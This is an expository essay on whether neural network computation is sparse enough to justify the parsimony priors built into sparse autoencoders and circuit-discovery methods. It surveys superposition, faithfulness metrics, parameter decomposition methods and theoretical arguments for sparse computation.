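# Is neural network computation sparse enough to justify preferring simple explanations?

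## Sparse autoencoders, circuits and the preference for few parts

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of the computations inside it. Programmers don't write these computations. Training produces them by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs are good, and researchers then try to work out what method the weights carry out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes this as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it.

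Sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery, two of the field's most popular methods, are designed to favour explanations with few parts. This preference is called a parsimony prior because it is built into the method before any evidence from the network is considered. It makes explanations easier to read. Whether it also makes them more accurate depends partly on how trained networks compute, which is an empirical matter, and partly on the much older question of whether simplicity is a sign of truth.

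### Inside a language model

Most of this research concerns transformer language models. Such a model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. To produce these scores, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which change with every text even though the weights stay the same. Researchers also describe a list of n activations as a vector, or a point in n-dimensional space.

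The main list is the residual stream. Each token position has its own, which starts as an encoding of the token. Every layer reads the stream and adds its results back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the initial encoding and all the results added so far. These results come from attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Attention heads carry information between positions. For example, a head at the end of a sentence can copy a name from the beginning. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers have studied more than most, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. An MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function. A simple example is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

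A basis is a set of directions for writing down activations, and the same vector has different coordinates in different bases. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that an MLP has a privileged basis, its neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no privileged basis. Ignoring normalisation steps, one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights that write to it and read from it without changing the model's behaviour.

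Individual neurons are often poor units for an explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Attention heads have the same problem, according to Sharkey and colleagues, and whole layers seem too coarse.

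The usual explanation is superposition. A feature here is a property or variable that the network itself represents and uses, such as the grammatical number of a subject. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a space of n dimensions could hold only n features. But the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n, and the superposition hypothesis is that networks use such directions to store more features than they have neurons. Because these directions overlap slightly, features interfere with each other, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. This interference stays low as long as each feature is active only rarely, because overlapping features are then seldom active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks", in which each feature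 would have a neuron to itself. If so, the features are still there to find, but in some basis other than the neurons.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find that other basis. It is a small separate network trained on many activation vectors from one place in the model. It learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gave the method the form that later papers build on, using a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary, the paper decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4000 units.

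The full set of directions is the dictionary, and the unit that goes with each direction is a latent. An encoder computes how active each latent is on the input vector x, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here f lists the activations of the latents, dᵢ is the dictionary direction of latent i, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training sets the directions along with W, b and c. It does so by minimising a loss with two terms:

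L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of the latents (the sum of their absolute values) multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. Increasing λ makes the latents sparser but the reconstruction less accurate.

Researchers would like to keep the L0, the number of nonzero latents, low. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that the loss uses L1 instead because a count is not differentiable, so gradient-based training cannot minimise it directly. An autoencoder could lower its L1 without changing its reconstruction by halving all its latents and doubling the length of all its directions, so the directions must have length one. L1 also penalises the size of the latents as well as their number, which makes activations too small, a bias called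 shrinkage. Suppose a single latent would reproduce some vector perfectly at an activation of 1, and λ is also 1. The loss is then (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = ½, so training settles on half the right value.

The parsimony prior comes from the λ term, the sparsity penalty. With thousands of directions in a space of a few hundred dimensions, many different combinations can add up to the same vector, and reconstruction error alone does not distinguish between them. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, also note that without the penalty an SAE could memorise its training data. Using the penalty to select a combination introduces a statistical assumption about how features are distributed. Moreover, a latent is a unit of the autoencoder and may not correspond to a feature of the network.

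Later variants drop the L1 term. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use a TopK rule, in which the encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the reconstruction error alone. This fixes the L0 directly and removes the downward pressure on activations, and *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, adopts TopK for this reason. The related BatchTopK rule, which *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses throughout, keeps the largest kB latents across a batch of B vectors, so one token can have more active latents than another.

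*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes the JumpReLU autoencoder, which gives every latent its own learned threshold. Activations above the threshold pass unchanged, and those below it become zero. The penalty is λ times the L0 itself. A small change in a threshold usually doesn't change the loss on a given input, so there is no slope for training to follow. The loss averaged over many inputs does have a slope, which training estimates from the activations close to the threshold.

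All these changes improve how SAEs handle sparsity, but they keep the preference for few latents. The TopK loss has no sparsity penalty, but an SAE with k = 32 still cannot use more than 32 latents to describe a vector, whatever the network is doing.

### How researchers find a circuit

An SAE describes activations at one place in a network, while a circuit is a proposed explanation of how the whole network produces a particular behaviour. Researchers treat the network as a computational graph, whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections through which one component affects another, and the circuit is the part of that graph they propose as the mechanism. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) wrote down the procedure for finding circuits that earlier researchers had followed by hand.

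A circuit analysis begins with a behaviour, a set of prompts that bring it out, and a metric. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, and the metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The researcher then chooses how finely to divide the model. The nodes can be whole attention heads and MLPs, single neurons, or SAE latents, as in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024).

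Then the researcher ablates components, which means replacing their activity with something uninformative and watching the metric. The simplest replacement is zero. But zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the average activity of earlier ones, so Wang and colleagues substitute an average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. That average preserves the grammar but removes the information about who is giving and who is receiving. Others object that a component would not normally take either value, and instead insert its activity on a different input. The choice of that input largely defines the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe in *MIB* that if the altered prompt swaps one name for a random one, the experiment is about preferring the right name to a random one, which is not quite the original question.

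The circuit includes only the components that matter. Conmy and colleagues automated this selection with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts from the output and works backwards through the graph, replacing the signal on one edge at a time with its value on an altered prompt. If this increases the difference between the predictions and the intact network's by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge. A higher τ tends to give a smaller circuit. Testing every node separately would take too much computation in graphs with very many nodes, such as those made of SAE latents, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients.

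### Testing what remains

Researchers then test the circuit. Write m(M) for the average value of the metric in the intact network M, m(∅) for its value when every node is ablated, and m(C) for its value when only the circuit C is left running and everything outside it is ablated. Faithfulness, in the normalised form that Marks and colleagues use, is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If the intact network favours the right name by 4 logits, the fully ablated one by 1 and the circuit alone by 3.4, the circuit has a faithfulness of 2.4/3, or 0.8. The ideal is 1. Completeness applies the same formula to what lies outside the circuit, written M∖C:

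completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The ideal score here is 0, because removing a complete circuit should remove the behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates circuits with the same two scores.

The original test of completeness was stricter. Wang and colleagues asked that the circuit and the network behave alike after removing *any* set K of the circuit's nodes from both, so that m(C∖K) stays close to m(M∖K) for every K. The normalised score checks only the case where K is the entire circuit. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so researchers sample them rather than check them all.

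A circuit is minimal if every part of it is needed. Wang and colleagues count a node v as needed if there is some set K of other nodes such that, once K is removed, removing v as well changes the metric a lot. They remove K first because a network could have two identical routes to the answer, either of which is enough. Removing a node from one route changes nothing while the other still works, so an experiment can show that the node does anything only if it first disables the other route.

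Some later papers define minimality more strictly. In *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), it means that the circuit should be as small as possible. The two definitions pick out different circuits in the two-route network. Both routes together pass the test of Wang and colleagues, since neither contains an idle part, but the smallest faithful circuit consists of only one route. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) makes the weaker definition precise. It counts a parameter as relevant if changing it affects the behaviour in at least one ablated version of the network. A complete circuit contains all the relevant parameters, and a minimal one contains only relevant parameters. A circuit that is both complete and minimal is therefore the set of relevant parameters, and the definition does not require this set to be small.

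Circuits also have to be judged on size, because the whole network passes the other two tests perfectly. It reproduces its own behaviour, and nothing remains outside it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives this as the reason for adding simplicity to the criteria. ACDC favours small circuits through its threshold, while *Circuit Compositions* (2024) uses an optimisation objective that balances faithfulness against minimality. The MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues measures faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes, from a thousandth of the network's edges to all of them, so a discovery method scores higher if its circuits become faithful while they are still small.

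### The argument for few parts

A modest case for preferring simple explanations is that they can be useful even if they don't mirror how the network computes. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how to evaluate explanations of AI systems, recommends short explanations because human mental capacity is limited. Rajamanoharan and colleagues similarly remark in their paper on gated autoencoders that a sparse and faithful decomposition would be useful even if the superposition hypothesis were false.

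Researchers often want more than a convenient summary. They want to say that a network reaches its answer by way of these latents or those heads, and for a method that favours few parts to support such a claim, few parts must be a mark of the right explanation. The argument for that has four premises:

1. The network's computation is sparse in some basis.
2. A sparsity penalty finds that basis.
3. The smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour is the one the network uses.
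4. Of two explanations that fit the evidence equally well, the simpler is more likely to be true.

Parts of this are easy to find in the literature, but usually separately. The suggestion that networks simulate larger, highly sparse networks is a version of the claim that computation is sparse. Sharkey and colleagues say that SAE training assumes features are sparsely present, and they list this assumption as a possible weakness of the method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats simplicity as a virtue of good explanations and reports that interpretability has no agreed way to measure it.

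Each premise can fail while the others hold. If a computation were dense in every basis, the smallest faithful circuit might be nearly the whole network and would still be the right one, but a TopK autoencoder would still return k latents. If the computation were sparse, the penalty could still favor the wrong basis. For example, a network could store a verb's number and tense as two features, while an SAE with a latent for each combination would describe every verb with one active latent. In the two-route network, the only problem is that the smallest circuit leaves out half of what the network does. Even when the other premises hold, simplicity may not indicate truth, because a count of parts ignores how much it takes to define each one, and twenty latents that each need a paragraph may make a longer explanation than two hundred neurons that each need a word.

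## What it would mean for a network's computation to be sparse

The argument for few parts begins with the premise that a network's computation is sparse in some basis. Something is sparse if most of its entries are zero, but a network has several things whose entries one could count. Researchers use the same word for at least five claims:

- few active units: on any one input, most units are at zero
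- rarely active units: each unit is at zero on most inputs
- few connections: most of the units active on an input have no direct effect on one another
- few weights: most of the network's weights are zero
- few components: the weights are a sum of parts, and any one input needs only a few of them

Sparse computation can mean that few units are active at once, where a unit is a neuron, an SAE latent or anything else with an activation. The L0 of an SAE counts active units in this sense. It can also mean that few connections matter, and an algorithm such as ACDC counts those. A third meaning is that each feature is rarely active, which superposition depends on. Each of these can be true when the others are false, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

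### How the five claims come apart

Suppose we record the activations of a layer's 100 units on 100 inputs. If two units are active on every input and the other 98 never are, each input activates few units, but those two units are always active. If all 100 units are instead active on the same two inputs and inactive on the rest, each unit is rarely active, but those two inputs activate the whole layer. Average L0, the mean number of active units per input, is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

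Sparse activity doesn't imply sparse connections either. Take two consecutive layers of 1,000 units, with ten active in each. If every weight between the layers is nonzero, each of the ten active units in the second layer depends on all ten in the first. If instead each unit connects only to its counterpart in the next layer, and all 1,000 units in each layer are active, the connections are sparse but the activity is dense.

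A network can have few connections between active units even when nearly all its weights are nonzero. Suppose two ReLU layers of 100 units are each divided into ten groups of ten. Each unit in the first layer has a positive weight to its counterpart in the second, zero weights to the other nine units in the counterpart's group, and negative weights to the 90 units in the other groups, so 9,100 of the 10,000 weights are nonzero. When an input activates one group, each of its ten units activates its counterpart, and the negative weights keep the other 90 units at zero. Only ten connections link active units. Whether this computation is sparse depends on whether keeping units inactive counts as part of the computation.

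The number of components in a matrix can differ greatly from the number of nonzero weights. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix in which every entry is 1 has a million nonzero weights, but all it does is add up its inputs and copy the total to every output. This is a rank-one matrix, meaning that its output depends on the input along only one direction and always lies along one direction. It therefore counts as a single component, even though it is fully dense. The identity matrix of the same size, which copies each input to the matching output, has only 1,000 nonzero weights, but it takes 1,000 rank-one components to build, and an input that activates every unit needs all of them.

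These examples also show that a sparse representation is different from a sparse computation. A network could read 100 binary digits and turn on one unit if the number of ones is odd. This representation of the answer is very sparse, but flipping any digit changes the answer, so a correct method must use all 100. An SAE trained on the last layer could correctly find a single latent for "odd", even though computing it involved every input. Activations are the results of computations, and a short description of a result is little evidence of how much computation produced it.

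### Sparse in which basis?

The number of zeros in an activation vector depends on the coordinates used to write it. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activation vectors before the nonlinear function include (3, 3) and (2, −2). Both have two nonzero entries in the neuron basis. In the basis d₁ = (1, 1) and d₂ = (1, −1), whose directions are also at right angles to each other, they are 3d₁ and 2d₂, with one nonzero entry each. But the vector (4, 0), which has one nonzero entry in the neuron basis, has two in the new one, where it is 2d₁ + 2d₂. Which basis is sparser therefore depends on which vectors the layer tends to produce.

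The same thing happens in regression, as Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri point out in *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (2021). Suppose an economist has 100 variables, and only their first principal component, the direction along which the data vary most, helps to predict the outcome. That component is a weighted sum of all the variables, so the model has one term in the basis of principal components but 100 in the original variables.

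If you choose the basis after fitting a model, you can always find one in which the model is sparse. If the fitted model is y = 3x₁ + 4x₂, define z = (3x₁ + 4x₂)/5 and the model becomes y = 5z. This works for any number of variables, so Giannone and colleagues conclude that a model can meaningfully be called sparse or dense only in a basis chosen in advance. The same problem arises with activations. A dictionary with one direction for every vector in the training data gives each of those vectors an L0 of 1, regardless of the network.

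Calling a network sparse "in some basis" therefore conveys almost no information unless something other than sparsity determines the basis. Researchers could choose the basis before looking at the data. If they learn it from the data instead, as an SAE does, they need a further check. For example, they could test whether a dictionary much smaller than the training set gives short descriptions of new activations, or whether changing an activation along one of the dictionary's directions has the effect it should have if the network uses that direction.

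Neurons are a natural candidate because they are the privileged basis of an MLP, the one in which its nonlinear function operates. Applying the same function in another basis can give a different result. For example, a ReLU applied to the neurons turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). In the basis of d₁ and d₂, the same vector has the coordinates 0 and 1. Since neither is negative, a ReLU applied to them would leave the vector unchanged. The only invertible changes of coordinates that don't affect the result of a ReLU are reordering the neurons and multiplying them by positive numbers.

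Zeros in the neuron basis also have a causal meaning. When a ReLU neuron outputs zero, its outgoing weights multiply zero, so it has no effect on later layers for that input. Many transformers instead use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that gives small negative values for many inputs where ReLU gives exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold below which a neuron counts as inactive.

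A sparse computation need not be sparse in neurons. If a network spreads each operation over many neurons, a list of neurons will be long even when the operations are few. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) accepts that a neuron-by-neuron description is perfectly accurate, but objects that it is longer than necessary and made of polysemantic parts. But Arora and colleagues report that circuits of neurons can be sparse.

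### Looking for sparsity in the weights

Braun and colleagues propose to decompose the weights rather than the activations. List all of a network's weights in one long vector θ. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes this vector as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component has as many entries as θ, so it can extend over many neurons and several layers. Braun and colleagues want the components to add up to the original weights, and they want a few of them to be enough to reproduce the output on any one input. They also want each component to be simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank and it spans few layers. They present these requirements as a way of finding the shortest description of the network's mechanisms.

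Training minimises a loss for each requirement. The first loss is the squared difference between θ and the sum of the components. For the second, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters on the current input, and treats the k most important as active. It then runs the network with only the sum of the active components as its weights, and penalises any difference from the original output. The third loss is the sum of the singular values of the active components' matrices, each raised to a power p between 0 and 1. A singular value measures how strongly a matrix acts along one of its independent directions, and minimising this loss pushes the weak ones to zero.

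Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy models for which they had a good idea of the right answer. One is a toy model of superposition that represents five features in two dimensions, or 40 in ten. Its weight matrix has a column for each feature, and when a feature is absent, its column has almost no effect. APD recovered the directions of the columns almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99. The recovered columns were too short, at 0.89 and 0.94 of the correct length in the two versions, which is similar to the shrinkage seen in SAEs with an L1 penalty.

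A harder model approximates 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), one for each input feature, with only 50 neurons. It computes each function with several neurons and uses each neuron for several functions. APD still found a component for every function. When Braun and colleagues split the 50 neurons between two layers, APD found components that spanned both, but more of them mixed two functions.

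APD is expensive, and someone has to choose k in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed the fixed k. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents and trains small networks to predict how important each subcomponent is on the current input. This causal importance, g, lies between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 may lose all of its strength, some of it or none. The loss is

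L = L_sum + β₁L_all + β₂L_layer + β₃ Σ gᵖ

L_sum is the squared difference between the subcomponents' sum and the original weights. L_all measures how much the random masks change the network's output when SPD applies them to all layers at once, and L_layer measures the change when SPD applies them to one layer at a time. The last term is the sparsity penalty, and the β's set the balance between the terms.

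SPD gives a fairly exact definition of sparse computation. A computation is sparse if, on each input, one can weaken or delete most subcomponents, in any combination, and the output stays nearly the same. A low L0 in an SAE does not imply that the network's computation is sparse in this sense.

On the toy model of superposition, SPD matched the directions of the columns to three decimal places and their lengths to within about one per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix into the middle of the model. In the version with five features, SPD found five subcomponents for the original matrix, each needed only when its feature is present, and two for the identity matrix, both needed for almost every input. So a method with a sparsity penalty can still find dense computation.

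In the 100-function model, SPD split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per function. More surprisingly, it split the matrix that carries the neurons' output back to the residual stream into 50 subcomponents that work as a single block. The network uses many of these 50 subcomponents together even when only one of the 100 input features is active. This trained network's computation is therefore dense even though its representation is sparse.

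APD had divided the same output matrix into 100 components, roughly one per feature. Bushnaq and colleagues believe this was a mistake caused by a poor choice of k. They could cause a similar mistake in SPD by setting β₃ too high, which split the block into about one subcomponent per feature and increased the reconstruction error. The sparse decomposition of this matrix was a product of the settings, but researchers looking only for the fewest active parts would have preferred it.

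### From toy models to language models

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the successor to SPD, and applies it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD adds a search for the most damaging masks, where SPD relied on random ones. It also penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, so it favours rarely used subcomponents as well as few subcomponents per input.

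The search for damaging masks addresses the problem of sparsity after the fact. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a spurious decomposition that invents a separate component for every input, chosen to give the right output on its own. Each input then uses exactly one component, but the components are unrelated to how the network works. This is the equivalent, for weights, of a dictionary with one direction per vector. VPD excludes it by requiring that unused components be removable in any combination. The invented components don't meet this requirement, because leaving a random half of them switched on would ruin the output.

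One test on the language model suggests that this works. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with between half and four times as many subcomponents as in their main run, and the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000. With transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate a layer's output from its input, the number of dictionary elements in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

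In the main run, VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available and used 9,972 of them. On average, 205 of those in use, or 2.1%, were causally important at a token position. These figures describe sparsity of components, not weights, since a single rank-one subcomponent of an MLP matrix in the model can contribute to all 2.4 million of the matrix's entries.

Those subcomponents only partly reproduce the model, which limits how much the figure of 205 means. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept every subcomponent with a causal importance above zero and removed the rest, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The other subcomponents also affect the predictions. Masks found by a 20-step search for damaging ones changed the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83, and masks from a 320-step search changed them by 40.2,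 compared with about 67 for setting all the weight matrices to zero.

Bushnaq and colleagues think a decomposition need not withstand every possible search by an adversary, who can exploit faint interference from parts that hardly matter in normal use. They admit that these parts are somewhat involved in the computation, and they have no settled view on how robust a decomposition should be. Under a stricter standard, more components would count as used, so the number a network uses depends partly on the standard chosen.

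They also caution that a short list of the parameters used on an input, which the method aims for, is "merely a proxy measure" for a short description of the computation. Components interact wherever the network applies a nonlinear function, and even a few of them could interact in complicated ways. VPD also assumes that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. Without some variation, it would have little basis for telling the mechanisms apart. According to a comment on the forum post announcing the paper, two circuits are much easier to separate once they are not in use practically all the time.

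In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) instead use activations to choose among decompositions. They observe that a weight matrix generally has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone don't determine which one the model uses. Their method, ASPD, trains an SAE and a decomposition of one weight matrix together. Each rank-one component of the decomposition is paired with its own SAE latent and contributes only when that latent is active. Training minimises the error in reconstructing both the activations and the matrix's output.

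This works on larger models, though only one matrix at a time. Cao and colleagues decomposed single matrices from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. To measure how coherent the components were, they gave a language model four texts that activated one component and a fifth that activated a different one, and asked it to find the odd one out. On Gemma-2-2B, the language model chose correctly 62% of the time for ASPD's components and 20% for VPD's, which is the rate for guessing. Adding ASPD's local reconstruction error to VPD's loss improved VPD, but it still did worse than ASPD.

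ASPD offers less evidence than VPD about how sparse the matrices are. Cao and colleagues fixed the average number of active components at 32 in advance for all three models. They also dropped VPD's requirements that the components add up to the weights and that unused components be removable independently, after finding that these had mixed or negative effects. Those requirements made VPD's count of components more than a consequence of its settings. ASPD's components may be easier to interpret, but they do not show that the model needs 32 of them.

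### The weak claim and the strong claim

Even a perfect decomposition of one matrix would not show how much of the network can be decomposed the same way. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) examines the common claim that networks represent features as directions. Smith finds the evidence convincing for the weak reading, that this holds for a good number of features, but considers it speculative that it holds for practically everything the network represents, which is the strong reading. No number of successful examples rules out that the network also works in other ways.

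Smith's distinction between weak and strong claims about directions also applies to sparsity. The weak claim is that some of what a network represents or computes is sparse, and the strong claim is that all of it is. In the 100-function model, the input matrix is sparse in its components and the output matrix is dense, so the weak claim is true and the strong claim is false. A researcher who finds a latent for some property needs only the weak claim to argue that the network represents that property, but would need the strong claim to argue from a complete list of latents that the network represents nothing else.

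One of Smith's arguments against the strong reading comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can follow a rule without containing anything that represents the rule. A language model might have a direction for "there is an open bracket" and reliably close its brackets, while no activation represents the rule that brackets come in pairs. The rule would exist only in how the weights work together, so a search for sparse features would find the open-bracket direction but not the rule.

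The replies to the post are mostly about what could count as evidence. One commenter doubted that existing techniques could distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people cannot interpret. Smith answered that a structure that had a clear function but didn't break down into separate one-dimensional directions would count against the hypothesis, and pointed to research on multidimensional features. Another commenter asked whether the MLPs in every transformer were already such structures. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward interpretation. On that interpretation, the strong hypothesis can be true only if whatever an MLP does beyond manipulating directions behaves like noise.

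In the same discussion, Smith argued that the stronger versions of the hypothesis imply that a large enough or well-tuned SAE should converge on a network's true set of features. Smith knew of no evidence that this happens, even in toy models. The steady number of subcomponents that VPD uses is a sign of such convergence, but it concerns weights rather than activations, and the number could stay the same while the subcomponents differ.

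Smith later concluded that the post had been too cautious and that its title should have said the hypothesis "is wrong". Smith's decisive objection is that the hypothesis leads to a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, someone still has to explain how the feature understands the concept. Smith thinks this defeats any version of the hypothesis in which every feature has a meaning people can understand. A version that says only that directions are the network's main internal format is easier to defend, but Smith doubts that one too. Smith now values SAEs as approximate tools for exploration.

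Someone can doubt the strong claim and still be somewhat optimistic about sparse explanations. One commenter on the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* wrote that things "don't seem very sparse in Transformers", but would not be surprised if small transformers had complete and satisfying sparse explanations. The commenter's reason was that the reality transformers learn to model can probably be explained in sparse terms.

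## Reasons to expect sparse computation

Geometry, the theory of computation, and what training tends to produce all gave researchers reasons to expect sparse computation before they trained any dictionaries. These reasons support different kinds of sparsity, and none of them rules out a network that computes densely. OpenAI has also taken a more direct approach by training language models with almost all of their weights at zero.

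### Interference between overlapping directions

Suppose a layer with m dimensions represents d features, where d is larger than m. Feature i has a direction wᵢ of length one. The activation vector h is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's value f. A neuron in the next layer can read feature i by taking the inner product of h with wᵢ:

wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), summed over all other features j

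Here fᵢ is the signal and the sum is interference. If the directions are random, the inner product of any two typically has a magnitude of about 1/√m and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The contributions of k other active features with values near 1 therefore partly cancel, and the interference is roughly √(k/m). In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, ten active features produce interference of about 0.1, which is small compared with a signal of 1. A thousand active features produce interference about as large as the signal. The estimate does not depend on the total number of features, so a layer can hold a great many of them as long as few are active together.

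Arranging the directions carefully, rather than at random, hardly lowers the average interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a classical lower bound of d(d − m)/m on the sum of the squared overlaps between d features in m dimensions. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap is therefore at least 0.030, compared with 0.032 for random directions.

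A nonlinear function can filter out some of the interference. In an example from the same survey, two features share a single dimension, with h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Reading them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) gives the right answer unless both are active, when h is 0 and both seem absent. The expected squared error is 2p². If the layer instead stores only f₁, and f₂ is always read as 0, the error is p. When p is 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it. Sharing is worse when p is above one half.

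Trained toy models behave much as this calculation suggests. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

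How few features have to be active depends on how the network reads them. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map needs a width that grows almost as k² to recover every combination of k active features to a fixed accuracy. A method that searches for the sparsest set of features consistent with h needs a width of only about k log(d/k). An MLP neuron falls between the two because it applies a nonlinear function to a linear reading. The width it needs depends on that function and on how the features are distributed.

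Computing with features is also harder than storing them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) estimates that the number of features a network can both store and compute with grows roughly as the square of the dimension, not exponentially. In its constructions, each feature is spread over many neurons. If real networks work this way, their computation would be sparse in the feature basis but not in the neuron basis.

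All of this applies only to features in superposition. A feature with its own dimension can be active on every token without interfering with other features. One toy model that Shi and colleagues review gives the most important features their own dimensions, drops the least important, and has the rest share dimensions. So the interference argument may not apply to the most important features.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition either. Suppose two features each lie along their own neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Shi and colleagues also describe models that have enough neurons for each feature to have its own, but in which several features end up on the same neuron because of chance in the initial weights.

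Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a clear case of interference in a trained language model, a one-layer transformer that passes 4,096 tokens through 256 dimensions. They calculated its virtual weights, which measure the direct effect of one unit on another through the residual stream. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to a next token raises the prediction of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That weight can only make predictions worse, and its size is hard to explain except as a side effect of sharing dimensions. This is good evidence that superposition occurs outside toy models, but it doesn't show how much of a network's computation involves superposition.

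### Functions built from small functions

A different argument concerns the functions that networks learn, regardless of how they store features. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function of d variables compositionally sparse if one can build it from smaller functions that each take only a few inputs. The number of smaller functions must grow no faster than a polynomial in d, and the limit on each one's inputs must stay the same however large d becomes.

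Every efficiently computable function, meaning one that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, is provably compositionally sparse. Any such calculation can be rewritten as a circuit with a polynomial number of logic gates, each with a bounded number of inputs. These gates are the smaller functions in the definition of compositional sparsity.

Deep networks can take advantage of compositional sparsity. Ignoring constants, a network with one hidden layer may need ε^(−d) parameters to approximate a compositionally sparse function of d variables to within ε, while a deep network with the same structure as the function needs only dε^(−2). With ten variables and an error of 0.1, the network with one hidden layer may need ten billion parameters, while the deep network needs a thousand. Danhofer and colleagues argue that this explains how deep networks can handle problems with very many variables.

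However, the theorem is too general to be evidence about how networks compute, because it applies to fully connected networks as well as sparsely connected ones. Running a fully connected network takes polynomial time, so the function it computes is compositionally sparse too. For example, multiplying a vector by a dense 1,000-by-1,000 matrix takes a million multiplications and 999,000 additions, each of which has two inputs.

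It is also unrelated to how many units are active. In the earlier example of 100 binary digits, one can combine the digits two at a time, but every input requires all 99 steps.

A network also does not have to use any particular decomposition of the function it learns. Danhofer and colleagues list two open questions: whether gradient descent alone can find a sparse decomposition, and which one a network would learn when there are several. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) does not require a learner to recover the original structure, because several structures can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) add in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that a computation spread over several layers can often be flattened into fewer, so even a network's layers may not correspond to steps in its method.

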